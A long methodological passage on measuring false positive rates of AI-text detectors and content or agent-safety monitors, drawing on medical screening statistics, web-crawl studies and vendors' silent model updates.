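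Writing under these conditions differs from ordinary coursework. The standard instructions for AITDNA gave people ten minutes to write 350 to 450 words, so they had to write at least 35 words a minute and had hardly any time to revise. Kharisma's impression was that people who complained of false flags often shared a tightly edited style, which ten minutes doesn't allow. Dycke and colleagues also paid participants at least the minimum wage and kept only the crowd workers who had written good essays in a pilot round. Other participants were students or came from writing workshops. The sample is unlikely to include nervous first-year students with weak English. Dycke and colleagues warn that the lab conditions influence how people write.

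People may write differently if they know about a detector. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), one group of writers learned that an AI detection tool would analyse their work and another did not. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a person had written. The paper attributes the differences in their choices to cues other than whether the writers had used AI. Because the writers were free to use AI, the experiment provides little direct evidence about unaided writing. It is still a reason to tell participants as little as ethics rules allow about which detector will score their essays and why.

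Universities already have a large supply of witnessed writing in typed, supervised exams. The writers are the same students whose coursework the detector checks, they don't need to be paid, and they are trying to do well. But they write exam answers quickly and without sources, so the detector's FPR on exams may differ from its FPR on coursework. Old data can help correct for this. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of exam answers and 0.2% of coursework from 2019, and 0.15% of this year's exam answers. If its FPR on coursework is still twice its FPR on exams, the coursework FPR is now 0.3%. This estimate assumes that the ratio between the two rates has stayed the same since 2019, which is a weaker assumption than a constant FPR.

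### Reviewing flagged and unflagged actions

A platform that monitors AI agents can take cases from live use and have experts label them, but it can't have them label every action. Reviewing only the flagged actions is convenient because they are already awaiting review, but it leads to verification bias, the error that arises when a test's result determines which cases get checked.

Suppose a platform's agents carry out a million actions in a month, and the monitor flags 2,000 of them. Experts review all 2,000 and find that 500 were unsafe and 1,500 were benign. The precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 25%. The FPR is 1,500 divided by the total number of benign actions, which depends on how many of the 998,000 unreviewed actions were unsafe.

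| Unsafe actions the monitor missed | Benign actions in total | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,500 | 0.150% | 100% |
| 500 | 999,000 | 0.150% | 50% |
| 9,500 | 990,000 | 0.152% | 5% |
| 499,500 | 500,000 | 0.300% | 0.1% |

As long as unsafe actions are rare, the platform can closely estimate the FPR by dividing the number of false flags by the total number of actions. This estimate is badly wrong only in the last row, where half of all actions are unsafe. The platform can't estimate sensitivity from the reviewed flags, because the same flags could come from a monitor that catches every unsafe action or from one that catches almost none.

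Experts can estimate how many unsafe actions the monitor missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions. If they review 2,000 and find two unsafe ones, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 1,000 unsafe actions and caught a third of the total. The exact 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 12% to 81%. The FPR is 0.15% across that whole range.

The two sets of reviews need to be weighted before they are pooled, because the experts reviewed every flagged action but only one in 499 of the others. Counting each reviewed unflagged action 499 times gives an estimated FPR of 0.15%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 43%, because the monitor flagged 1,500 of the 3,498 benign actions in the combined reviews.

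The experts don't need to review every flag. If they review a random 400 of the 2,000 and find 300 benign, the estimated FPR for that month is 0.15%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. At five minutes each, 400 reviews take about 33 hours. Getting the same precision by running the monitor on known benign actions would take hundreds of thousands of them, because the monitor would flag very few. The method depends on the experts judging the flagged actions correctly, so the time saved is worth spending on second opinions.

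This method works poorly for essays, because reviewers can't tell by reading whether a flag is correct. Universities do investigate flags, but when some cases stay unresolved, their case files give only a range for the FPR. Suppose that at the university with 9,800 human essays and 294 flags, students admit to using AI in 150 of the flagged essays, clear themselves with a full version history in 30, and leave 114 unresolved. If all the admissions are true, between 30 and 144 flags were false, and the FPR was between 0.3% and 1.5%. A university that counted only the cleared cases as false positives would report the lower figure, because it would count every honest student who kept no drafts as having used AI.

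### A study plan for one university

Suppose this university wants to be confident that the detector's FPR on its students' writing is below 0.1%, which would mean fewer than ten false flags among 9,800 human essays. It plans to collect supervised essays, one per student, so that one unusual writer can't produce several flags. In the plan, the university specifies the detector version, the threshold, the minimum essay length, and whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag. It also assigns someone who can't see the verdicts to decide which essays to exclude. The essays reach the detector through the normal submission system.

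By the rule of three, 3,000 essays without a flag would be enough. Allowing one or two flags requires more essays but makes a good detector less likely to fail by chance. The table shows how likely a detector with a true FPR of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, would be to pass each test. A detector with an FPR of exactly 0.1% would pass each test about 5% of the time. The costs assume $25 per essay, with $15 for an hour of the student's time and $10 for supervision and administration.

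| Flags allowed | Essays needed | Chance that the good detector passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% | $75,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% | $119,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% | $158,000 |

Most of the cost is people's time. Dycke and colleagues, the Darmstadt group, balked at $1,500 in scanning fees, a sum that would pay for only 60 supervised essays. Using exams that the university holds anyway would remove most of the cost, but checking the FPR separately for particular groups would raise it again. If international students write a tenth of the essays, the largest test includes only about 630 of theirs. Even if the detector flagged none of those, its FPR for international students could still be nearly 0.5%. To hold the detector to the same standard for them, the university would need 6,300 essays from international students alone.

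The university should choose one row of the table in advance and stop early only if the detector fails. Suppose it instead collected 3,000 essays and passed the detector if there were no flags, went on to 4,750 if there were some and passed it if the total was one, and otherwise went on to 6,300 and allowed two. This would give a bad detector three chances to pass. One with an FPR of exactly 0.1% would pass about 9% of the time, nearly double the intended 5%. If the university chooses the last row, it stops at the third flag, since the detector can no longer pass. A detector with an FPR of 1% would reach that point after about 300 essays on average, at a cost of $7,500.

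Stopping at a flag makes the simple estimate of the FPR too high. If the third flag comes on essay 400, dividing 3 by 400 gives 0.75%. The unbiased estimate leaves out the last flag and the last essay, which gives 2 in 399, or 0.50%.

Many universities will be able to afford about 1,000 essays. If the detector flags none of them, the study rules out FPRs above 0.3% but no lower ones. That is still useful, because a detector whose FPR had risen to 0.5% would produce at least one flag 99% of the time, so the study would catch any failure remotely like the one in the kidney trial. But an FPR of 0.3% would mean 29 false flags among the 9,800 human essays. If AI wrote 2% of essays and the detector's sensitivity were 98%, about one flag in eight would be false. A flag with that error rate can justify asking a student for drafts or talking through the essay, but not a penalty without other evidence.

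The university could get a tighter bound by pooling its results with those of other universities. If six universities each test 1,000 essays with the same version, threshold and protocol, and see no flags, they can together exclude an average false positive rate above 0.05%. They should agree to pool before any of them sees its results, because a university with two flags may otherwise drop out. A university on its own can raise the threshold as a precaution. This can only reduce false flags, but the university can't measure the reduction from a sample that had no flags to begin with. It would also miss more AI-written essays.

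## Estimating the error rate from old negatives and unlabelled recent data together

A university that can't pay for thousands of supervised essays can still run the detector on essays from before 2022 and on this year's essays, and count the flags in each set. Nobody knows for certain who wrote this year's essays, but the share flagged depends partly on the detector's FPR, and so limits what the FPR can be.

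### The flag rate as an upper bound

Every flag falls on either an AI-written text or a human one. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the flag rate is

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives

*q* − *f* = *p* × (*s* − *f*)

If the detector flags AI text at least as often as human text, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the FPR is at most the flag rate. The proof needs no labels, no old data and no assumption about how writing has changed. For example, OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex denies about 1% of the actions it reviews, so it wrongly denies at most about 1% of the benign ones.

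The flag rate exceeds the FPR by *p* × (*s* − *f*), which is small when AI text or misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%:

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Flag rate as a multiple of the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 24% | 21.7% | 217 |

The bound is tight if unsafe actions are much rarer than false alarms, as in the first row. In the last row, the prevalence is about what *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates for web pages in August 2026. The bound there is that the detector wrongly flags at most 21.7% of human pages, which is too loose to help anyone decide whether to trust it.

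A tester can sometimes get a tighter bound on the FPR by testing a group that rarely uses AI. If the FPR were the same in every academic field, Pangram's flag rate of 2.1% on recent chemistry abstracts would also cap its FPR on theology abstracts. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the theology abstracts, so at least a quarter of them would contain AI text. But the FPR may well differ between fields, and the chemistry rate comes from a handful of flagged abstracts at most.

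### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the same equation for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The table applies it to a detector with 98% sensitivity, first when it flags 20% of essays and then when it flags 1.2%.

| FPR | Prevalence if 20% flagged | Correct flags | Prevalence if 1.2% flagged | Correct flags |
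|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 19.6% | 96% | 0.21% | 17% |
| 1.1% | 19.5% | 96% | 0.10% | 8% |
| 1.2% | 19.4% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 19.2% | 94% | −0.31% | impossible |

When the detector flags 20% of the essays, a small error in the FPR barely changes the estimated prevalence. But when it flags only 1.2%, raising the FPR from 1.0% to 1.1% halves the estimate, and raising it to 1.2% implies that every flagged student is innocent.

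A negative prevalence, like the one in the last row, rules out the combination of error rates that produced it, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The flag rate is an average of the FPR and the sensitivity, so it must lie between them. If a detector flags a smaller share of recent texts than of old ones, and the difference is too large to be chance, its FPR must have fallen, unless it flags AI text less often than human text. The detector MAGE is a likely example, since its flag rate on manuscripts sent to an editing company fell from 21.9% to 10.1% after 2022.

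Sampling error in the known negatives also adds to the error of the corrected estimate. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the FPR, because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

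To estimate the FPR instead of the prevalence, a university can rearrange the equation once more:

*f* = (*q* − *p* × *s*) / (1 − *p*)

This requires an outside estimate of the prevalence, perhaps from an anonymous survey of students. Suppose the detector flags 20% of essays and has a sensitivity of 98%. If the survey finds that AI wrote 18% of the essays, the estimated FPR is 2.9%. At 19% it is 1.7%, and at 20% it is 0.5%. Surveys about cheating are rarely accurate to within one percentage point, so this method can't measure a low FPR where AI use is common.

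### Two detectors instead of labels

A second detector can sometimes replace the missing labels. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) worked out this method for two medical tests applied to the same people in two populations.

Suppose a university runs two detectors on the essays from two departments. For each essay, both detectors flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each department supplies three separate numbers, which makes six in all. There are also six unknowns, namely the prevalence in each department and the FPR and sensitivity of each detector. The university can therefore solve for all of them without knowing who wrote any essay, provided that:

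- the prevalence differs between the departments;
- each detector has the same error rates in both departments;
- the detectors' errors are independent.

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary example, explains independence to mean that once we know an animal's true status, knowing one test's result "will not change our belief" in the other's. Two independent detectors that each have an FPR of 1% would both flag only one human essay in 10,000. If both flag far more essays than that, AI must have written most of the extra ones.

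The equations have a second solution, in which the labels for human and AI text are swapped and both detectors are worse than chance. The data fit both solutions equally well, so the university has to rule out the second by assuming that the detectors are better than chance, which is easy to justify for any detector good enough to use.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a southern US school district, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7%, and 1,322 people at a Missouri sanatorium, where it was 71.7%. The estimated FPRs were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine. The estimated miss rates, 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine, were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that other researchers had found in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

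They also tried a method from 1969 that resembles testing detectors on old text. It estimates the FPR in a population where hardly anyone has the disease, treating the standard test as correct. This gave 1.7% for the Tine test, almost the same as the 1.6% from their own method.

If one of the populations is essays from 2019, the method assumes that the FPR is the same on old and new essays, but the university wants to find out whether that is true. Using essays from two current departments avoids that assumption, but then the FPR has to be the same in both departments, say for chemists and theologians. With three detectors, a single current population is enough because it supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns, but all three detectors must make independent errors.

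Detectors trained on the same data probably don't err independently. Suppose two detectors each have an FPR of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, and each flags half of the human essays that the other wrongly flags. Both then flag the same 0.5% of human essays, fifty times as many as independence implies. If their errors on AI essays are independent, solving Hui and Walter's equations gives an FPR of 0.45%, less than half the true rate, whatever the prevalence in the two departments. This is because the method counts many of the shared errors as AI essays. If the detectors always erred on the same human essays, the estimated FPR would fall to zero.

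Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied this kind of dependence in medical tests. When two of three tests make the same errors, they look more accurate than they are, and the third looks less accurate than it is. A school comparing two related detectors with an unrelated one could therefore reject the unrelated one for not making the same mistakes as the other two.

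Two of Pangram's detectors, Pangram 4 and an open model that anyone can download and run, make overlapping errors, though on AI text. On a public benchmark, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. The researchers suggest that the two may share training data or a detection strategy, and they left Pangram 4 out of their estimates.

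They paired the open model instead with Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to two language models and isn't trained on labelled examples. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that were at least partly in English, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, against 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This comparison slightly overstates their independence, because the open model errs more on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, so independent errors should coincide less often than the overall rates imply. Allowing for length on the English-only pages and treating bilingual pages separately lowers the expected number to roughly 5,000, but the overlap in false positives is still small.

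### Thirty web crawls as negative controls

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October 2026, combines old negatives with unlabelled recent data on a much larger scale. It covers 5.1 million pages from 71 scans of the public web, made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. The researchers wanted to know how many pages contain text that AI wrote or edited, and for that they needed the detectors' error rates. They proceeded as follows:

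1. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark.
2. They ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022 and assumed that nearly all the flags were false.
3. They estimated the FPR separately for groups of pages, defined by language, length, type of domain and the site's position in the web's network of links.
4. They estimated sensitivity from benchmarks of known AI text, leaving out any that overlapped with a detector's training data.
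5. They fitted the flag-rate equation to every group in every crawl, let the error rates shift once after 2021, and weighted the groups by their share of the web.

The fourth step mattered because the correction divides by sensitivity. Leaving out the overlapping benchmarks lowered the open model's estimated sensitivity on AI-written English text from 90% to 73%. Keeping them would have understated the prevalence by roughly a fifth.

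The second step revealed how badly the benchmark thresholds fitted real web pages. These are the shares of pre-2022 pages that each detector flagged:

| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
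| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

With the 1% figure and a sensitivity of 72%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate that 39% of the bilingual pages contain AI text, which is far too high for pages that predate ChatGPT by years. The open model's false positives also cluster within websites, which suggests that it reacts to page templates more than to prose.

To check that these flags were errors, the researchers ran Pangram 4 on 670 random pages from each of the 30 crawls. The open model had flagged 1,593 of these 20,100 pages, and Pangram 4 found no AI writing in any of them. Pangram 4 flagged only two pages, neither of which the open model had flagged.

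This check is weaker than it looks, because Pangram trains its detectors on human text from 2021 and earlier. Pangram 4 may have learned to label pages like these as human regardless of who wrote them. Still, it is not credible that AI wrote or edited more than a quarter of bilingual web pages before 2022, so the old crawls are good evidence of how often the open model erred on web pages from 2019 to 2021.

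However, the study's statistical model allows for a little AI text in the control crawls, and it attributes some of the open model's flags to that text instead of counting them as false positives. This is probably why its estimates for 2019 are implausibly high.

### How far the FPR may drift

The control crawls end in 2021, so the researchers had to assume how much the FPR might have changed for later pages. They expressed this assumption as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before fitting the model. Under this prior, the log-odds that a detector correctly passes a human page shift after 2021 by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

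In 95% of cases, a shift from this distribution lies between −0.98 and 0.98. This multiplies or divides the odds of a false flag by at most 2.66. An FPR of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 2.66 gives odds of 0.0269, which is an FPR of 2.6%, and dividing gives 0.4%. The same prior allows these changes in the rates from the control crawls:

| FPR before 2022 | 95% range after 2021 |
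|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| 4.5% | 1.7% to 11.2% |
| 28.5% | 13.0% to 51.5% |

The choice of prior matters because flag counts from a single detector can't separate a rising FPR from rising AI use. Suppose the open model flagged 4.5% of some group of pages before 2022 and flags 20% of them now, with a sensitivity of 72%. Each row below reproduces the current flag rate exactly:

| FPR now | Prevalence now |
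|---|---|
| 1.7% | 26% |
| 4.5% | 23% |
| 11.2% | 14% |
| 20% | 0% |

Scoring another million pages wouldn't help choose between the rows. The researchers acknowledge the problem. They gave all pages in a language category the same shift because they couldn't tell drift within a smaller group from a change in that group's prevalence.

Binoculars could help settle how many of the open model's recent flags on English pages are correct if it were good at recognising AI text. In recent crawls, it flagged 8% to 13% of the pages that the open model flagged, whereas on benchmarks it caught 34% to 73% of AI-involved texts. If it caught even 34% of AI-involved pages on the web and wrongly flagged 3% of human pages, at most about a third of the open model's recent flags would be correct. In the fitted model, Binoculars instead has a much lower sensitivity on web pages than on any benchmark.

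That is plausible, because Binoculars may miss text from newer models, and the open model's flags rose steeply after chatbots became popular. But if so, Binoculars adds little as a second detector, and by the study's own measure it was close to uninformative on these pages. The researchers could learn more by running Pangram 4 on a sample of recent pages that the open model flagged, since the two shared no false positives in the old sample. Pangram 4's FPR on recent prose would still be uncertain.

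The study estimates that 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval is narrow even though the prior lets the FPR more than double, probably because the model allows only one shift, at the start of 2022, and keeps the FPR constant afterwards. Five of the crawls fall between that date and ChatGPT's release, when there was still little AI text online, and the flags in those crawls largely determine the size of the shift. The model therefore makes little allowance for a gradual change in how people wrote between 2023 and 2026, which is the change that chatbots would be most likely to cause.

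Other versions of the model confirm that the form of the drift matters more than the width of the prior:

| Assumption about drift | AI text in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| One shift, various widths and other settings | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| A small random change at every crawl | 9% to 22% |

The version without drift fits the data much worse. The researchers tried the random changes only on a pilot sample, where they could not distinguish them from a single shift. They preferred the single shift because a freely drifting FPR accounted for much of the late rise in flags, and they say the final prevalence depends on this choice.

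They also fitted a version in which prevalence never changes and a single shift in the detectors has to explain the whole rise in flags. It fits extremely badly, but that only rules out a sudden jump in the FPR. A gradual increase in the FPR could still produce a gradual rise in flags. It could account for most of the apparent AI text only if the FPR on ordinary English pages had become several times as high, and there is no evidence of that. A smaller increase could easily go unnoticed.

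A standard deviation of 0.5 is not especially cautious. Between the 2021 and 2022 admissions cycles, the share of essays that Pangram called AI or mixed rose from 1.6% to 2.8%, a shift of 0.57. The researchers could have tested their choice by measuring how much each group's FPR moved between 2019 and 2021, but their model assumes it was constant over those years.

### Blood samples from before the pandemic

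Epidemiologists faced a similar problem in April 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the new coronavirus, and 50 tests, or 1.5%, were positive. To measure the test's FPR, they used 401 samples from people known not to have had the virus, mostly blood drawn before the epidemic, and two of those tested positive.

The measured FPR was therefore 0.5%, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. At an FPR of 1.5%, false positives would account for all 50 positive results. After adjusting for demographic differences, the researchers nevertheless reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which implied 50 to 85 times the official count.

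Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw counts and found them consistent with any infection rate from 0% to 1.8%. The width of this range doesn't depend on using a prior. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) uses none and also finds the survey inconclusive, because the result depends so heavily on the FPR.

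The Santa Clara researchers later added more known negatives, for a total of 13 specificity studies, and pooled them as if the test had the same FPR in each. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the rates differed by more than chance would explain. They assumed instead that each study's specificity, on the log-odds scale, comes from the same bell curve, and estimated the curve's spread from the studies. They modelled sensitivity the same way, but only three studies had measured it. With weak priors on the two spreads, the range for the infection rate was as wide as 0% to 16%, mainly because the sensitivity was so uncertain. With stronger priors, the range was 0.1% to 2.1%.

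In the second analysis, the estimated standard deviation of specificity between studies was 0.72, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.15. This is somewhat more than the 0.5 that the web researchers assumed for drift, though the comparison is loose because laboratories and patients differ in ways that web crawls don't. Gelman and Carpenter had 13 studies from which to estimate the spread, while the web researchers had only one transition, the arrival of chatbots.

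Old blood samples also show that an FPR measured in one population can be far too low for another. *Fcγ-Receptor-Based Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assays for Sensitive, Specific, and Persistent Detection of Anti-SARS-CoV-2* reports how a commercial antibody test performed on pre-pandemic blood. None of 139 German samples tested positive, but the FPR was 9% in one panel from Ghana and 26% in another. *Cross-reactive immunity against SARS-CoV-2 N protein in Central and West Africa* therefore recommends checking a test on local pre-pandemic samples before using it in a survey. A university follows the same advice when it tests a detector on its own old essays.

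Local samples may not be enough if the FPR was already changing. In *SARS-CoV-2 Serosurveillance Reveals Pre-pandemic Cross-Reactivity*, Sy, Baudi and colleagues (2025) tested 437 samples that clinics in Senegal had collected from 2017 to 2019, and 39.1% were positive. In the Kédougou region, the rate rose from 20.6% in 2017 to 49.6% in 2019. In 2020, 37.3% of the region's samples were positive.

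If the test detects 98% of real infections, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a 2020 infection rate of 22% with the 2017 baseline and an estimate far below zero with the 2019 baseline. A survey that used old samples from only one year would not have revealed this discrepancy.

Nobody knows what caused these false positives. *Validation of Commercial SARS-CoV-2 Immunoassays in a Nigerian Population* cites studies in which malaria was the suspected cause. Sy and colleagues found similar false positive rates in people with and without malaria, and think exposure to related coronaviruses is a more likely explanation. Without knowing the cause, one can't tell which characteristic to weight by, so one can't correct the old rate by reweighting.

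In one respect, the problem is easier for blood than for text, because the new virus didn't change the blood of people who never caught it, whereas chatbots may have influenced how people write even when they aren't using one.

### Discounting historical controls

Researchers running drug trials also have to decide how far to trust old data. They compare treated patients with a control group, and can recruit fewer new controls if they reuse control patients from earlier trials. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions for doing this. For example, the earlier patients should come from a recent study with the same entry criteria and methods of evaluation, and there should be no other reason to expect different results. Old essays fail the last condition, because the arrival of chatbots is an obvious reason to expect a different FPR.

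Pocock also proposed a way to use imperfect historical controls. The analyst treats the difference between the old and current rates as a random error with a mean of zero and chooses its variance. A large variance gives the old data little influence. The drift prior in the web study is a version of this idea.

With such a prior, even an unlimited archive of old essays provides little information. If a test on *n* recent human essays measures an FPR of *f*, the variance of its log-odds is about 1 / (*n* × *f* × (1 − *f*)). This equals the prior's variance of 0.25 (0.5 squared) when *n* × *f* × (1 − *f*) = 4. An infinite number of old essays is therefore about as informative as a set of recent essays large enough to contain four false positives, which is about 400 essays at an FPR of 1% and about 4,000 at 0.1%. A university that believes this prior would gain almost nothing by scanning another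 100,000 essays from 2019.

A power prior discounts the old data more directly, by giving each old item a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector flagged 10 of 10,000 old essays, which gives an FPR of 0.1% with an exact interval of 0.05%–0.18%. With a weight of 0.1, these count as one flag in 1,000 essays, and the interval widens to 0.003%–0.56%. The best estimate is still 0.1%, so a power prior adds uncertainty but does not correct any bias.

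Now suppose the university also collects 1,000 supervised essays and the detector flags five. The combined estimate depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight on the old essays | Combined FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 0.30% |
| 0 | 0.50% |

If the FPR were still 0.1%, five or more flags among 1,000 essays would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The flag rates for the old and new essays clearly differ, so the university should give the old essays little weight. Some versions of the power prior reduce that weight automatically when the old and new data differ.

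Meta-analytic priors replace the chosen weight with an estimate. Statisticians measure how much the control rate normally varies between past studies and use that to predict its range in a new one, much as Gelman and Carpenter did for specificity. A university could treat each year of old essays as a separate study, but the prediction would still cover only the kind of variation that occurred before 2022. To allow for a new study unlike all the earlier ones, statisticians often add a second, much vaguer component to the prior, though they must again use judgement to decide how much probability to give it.

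Drug trials normally have some current control patients, so researchers can check whether the historical controls are misleading. The web study had no recent pages known to be written by humans, and a university that relies on old essays and flag counts has no recent essays known to be written by students. Even a few hundred essays written under supervision would give the university some way to tell if its discount was too small.

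## When the vendor changes the detector without notice

The fourth premise is that the version someone tested is the version in use. Most commercial detectors run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace one without changing anything the customer sees. Even a false positive rate estimated from 6,300 supervised essays would then apply only to the old version.

### Three versions in five days

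Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026. Two days later, according to Masrour and colleagues, version 3.3.1 replaced it in all the company's products. It used the same model but divided documents of over 450 words into segments differently. On 18 May Pangram shipped version 3.3.2, a bug fix that changed fewer than 3% of predictions.

That change is large relative to the detector's FPR, which is about 0.04% on the vendor's own human texts, or four errors in 10,000. A fix that alters up to 300 verdicts in 10,000 could remove all four errors or add dozens. Pangram reports that overall performance improved. However, Masrour and colleagues give only one table of false positive rates, without separate figures for the two later versions, including 3.3.2, which the NeurIPS chairs and Epoch AI used.

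Earlier versions lasted longer. Version 3.1 dates from 16 January and was current for 42 days, until *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) announced its successor on 27 February. Version 3.2 was current for 75 days. Pangram 4 followed in July, and The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives 30 September as the last day Pangram 3 would be available. If the company kept to that date, the authors whose papers NeurIPS rejected can no longer have them rescored by the version that flagged them. By November, Desai and colleagues were testing version 4.1.

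These version changes may well have helped honest writers. Pangram reports that Pangram 4 makes 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor, so a university that relied on a test of version 3 would probably overestimate the current FPR. With version 3.3, Pangram (2026) also promised never to misclassify more human text in order to catch more AI text.

But that promise concerns the overall rate, and the same announcement mentions a slight rise in false positives on human text that had gone through Google Translate. A school with many such essays could have been worse off after the update. The documentation for versions 3.1 and 3.3 shows a similar pattern. Across twelve nearly identical datasets, false flags fell from about 860 to about 190. On three of them (Amazon reviews, long creative writing and technical documentation), the newer version raised one false flag each where the older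 version had raised none, though three flags are too few to matter.

### Other vendors' release notes

Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes going back to 2023, has nearly identical entries for October 2025 and February 2026. Both describe improved detection of AI text "while maintaining a low false positive rate", but neither gives the rate. Reports looked the same after each update, and Turnitin did not rescore old ones. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) therefore warned that a student's draft and final submission could get different scores if an update came between them.

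Some of Turnitin's changes affected false positives. In May 2023 it changed how the detector treats the first and last few sentences of a document, where it had seen more false positives than elsewhere. An update on 6 December 2023 introduced a bug that let the detector score submissions under 300 words, which Turnitin considers too short, and the company took nine days to fix it. In July 2024 it stopped displaying scores from 1% to 19%. An instructor who treated any score above zero as a flag would have had a lower FPR from that day, even if the model had not changed.

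A vendor can also run two versions at once. In December 2023 GPTZero gave some visitors to its home page a new model that classified text as human, AI or mixed, while its dashboard still used a two-class model. A student and an instructor could have checked the same essay on the same day and got different probabilities. GPTZero overhauled its training data in the summer of 2025 (Napier, 2025, *GPTZero's Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025*), and it updated the detector again in August, after the release of GPT-5.

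Copyscape's *Release Notes* list four models of its AI detector between 14 July and 14 October 2025, numbered 1.0.01, 1.0.04, 1.0.11 and 1.0.14. The list skips the ten other numbers in that range, although Copyscape may never have released models that used them.

Vendors also change monitors of unsafe content. OpenAI offers developers a free model that scores text and images for categories such as violence and harassment. OpenAI's guide to the model, *Moderation*, warns that the company plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A platform that blocks every post with a violence score above 0.8 could block more harmless posts after an upgrade. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said that scores would be much more consistent across future models, which should reduce the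 problem.

### How updates to Perspective API changed published results

The best evidence of the effects of a silent update comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. They write that Jigsaw retrained the model silently, with no changelog and no way for researchers to keep using an older version.

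Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by using Perspective to rescore about 99,000 short prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. Other researchers had scored the dataset with Perspective by 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, though its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

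Many of the prompts that the newer version stopped flagging had plainly been false positives. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. So the newer version was probably better, at least on prompts like these.

The change still spoiled comparisons between old and new results. HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models, kept the toxicity results it had recorded when each model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The main toxicity result changed for 13 of the 37 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

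The fall in toxic prompts probably exaggerates how much stricter the old version was on ordinary text. The dataset's makers used Perspective's scores to pick equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, so the top range contained many sentences that the old version had scored too high. Almost any other version would score some of those lower, even if it flagged as much ordinary text overall. Anyone who builds a test set to track a monitor should therefore choose the texts without using that monitor's scores.

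### What a pooled rate measures

Suppose a university scores 1,000 old essays every month for a year and doesn't record the version. For eleven months the detector's FPR is 0.01%, and in the last month a new version raises it to 0.05%. The expected rate over the year is

(11 × 0.01% + 1 × 0.05%) / 12 = 0.013%

The 0.013% is a fair estimate of how often the detector erred during the year, but neither version has that FPR. The version that will score next month's essays has an FPR of 0.05%, nearly four times as high. More essays from the same year would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.05%. If we don't know which version scored each essay, we also don't know the weights in the average, so we can't recover the separate rates.

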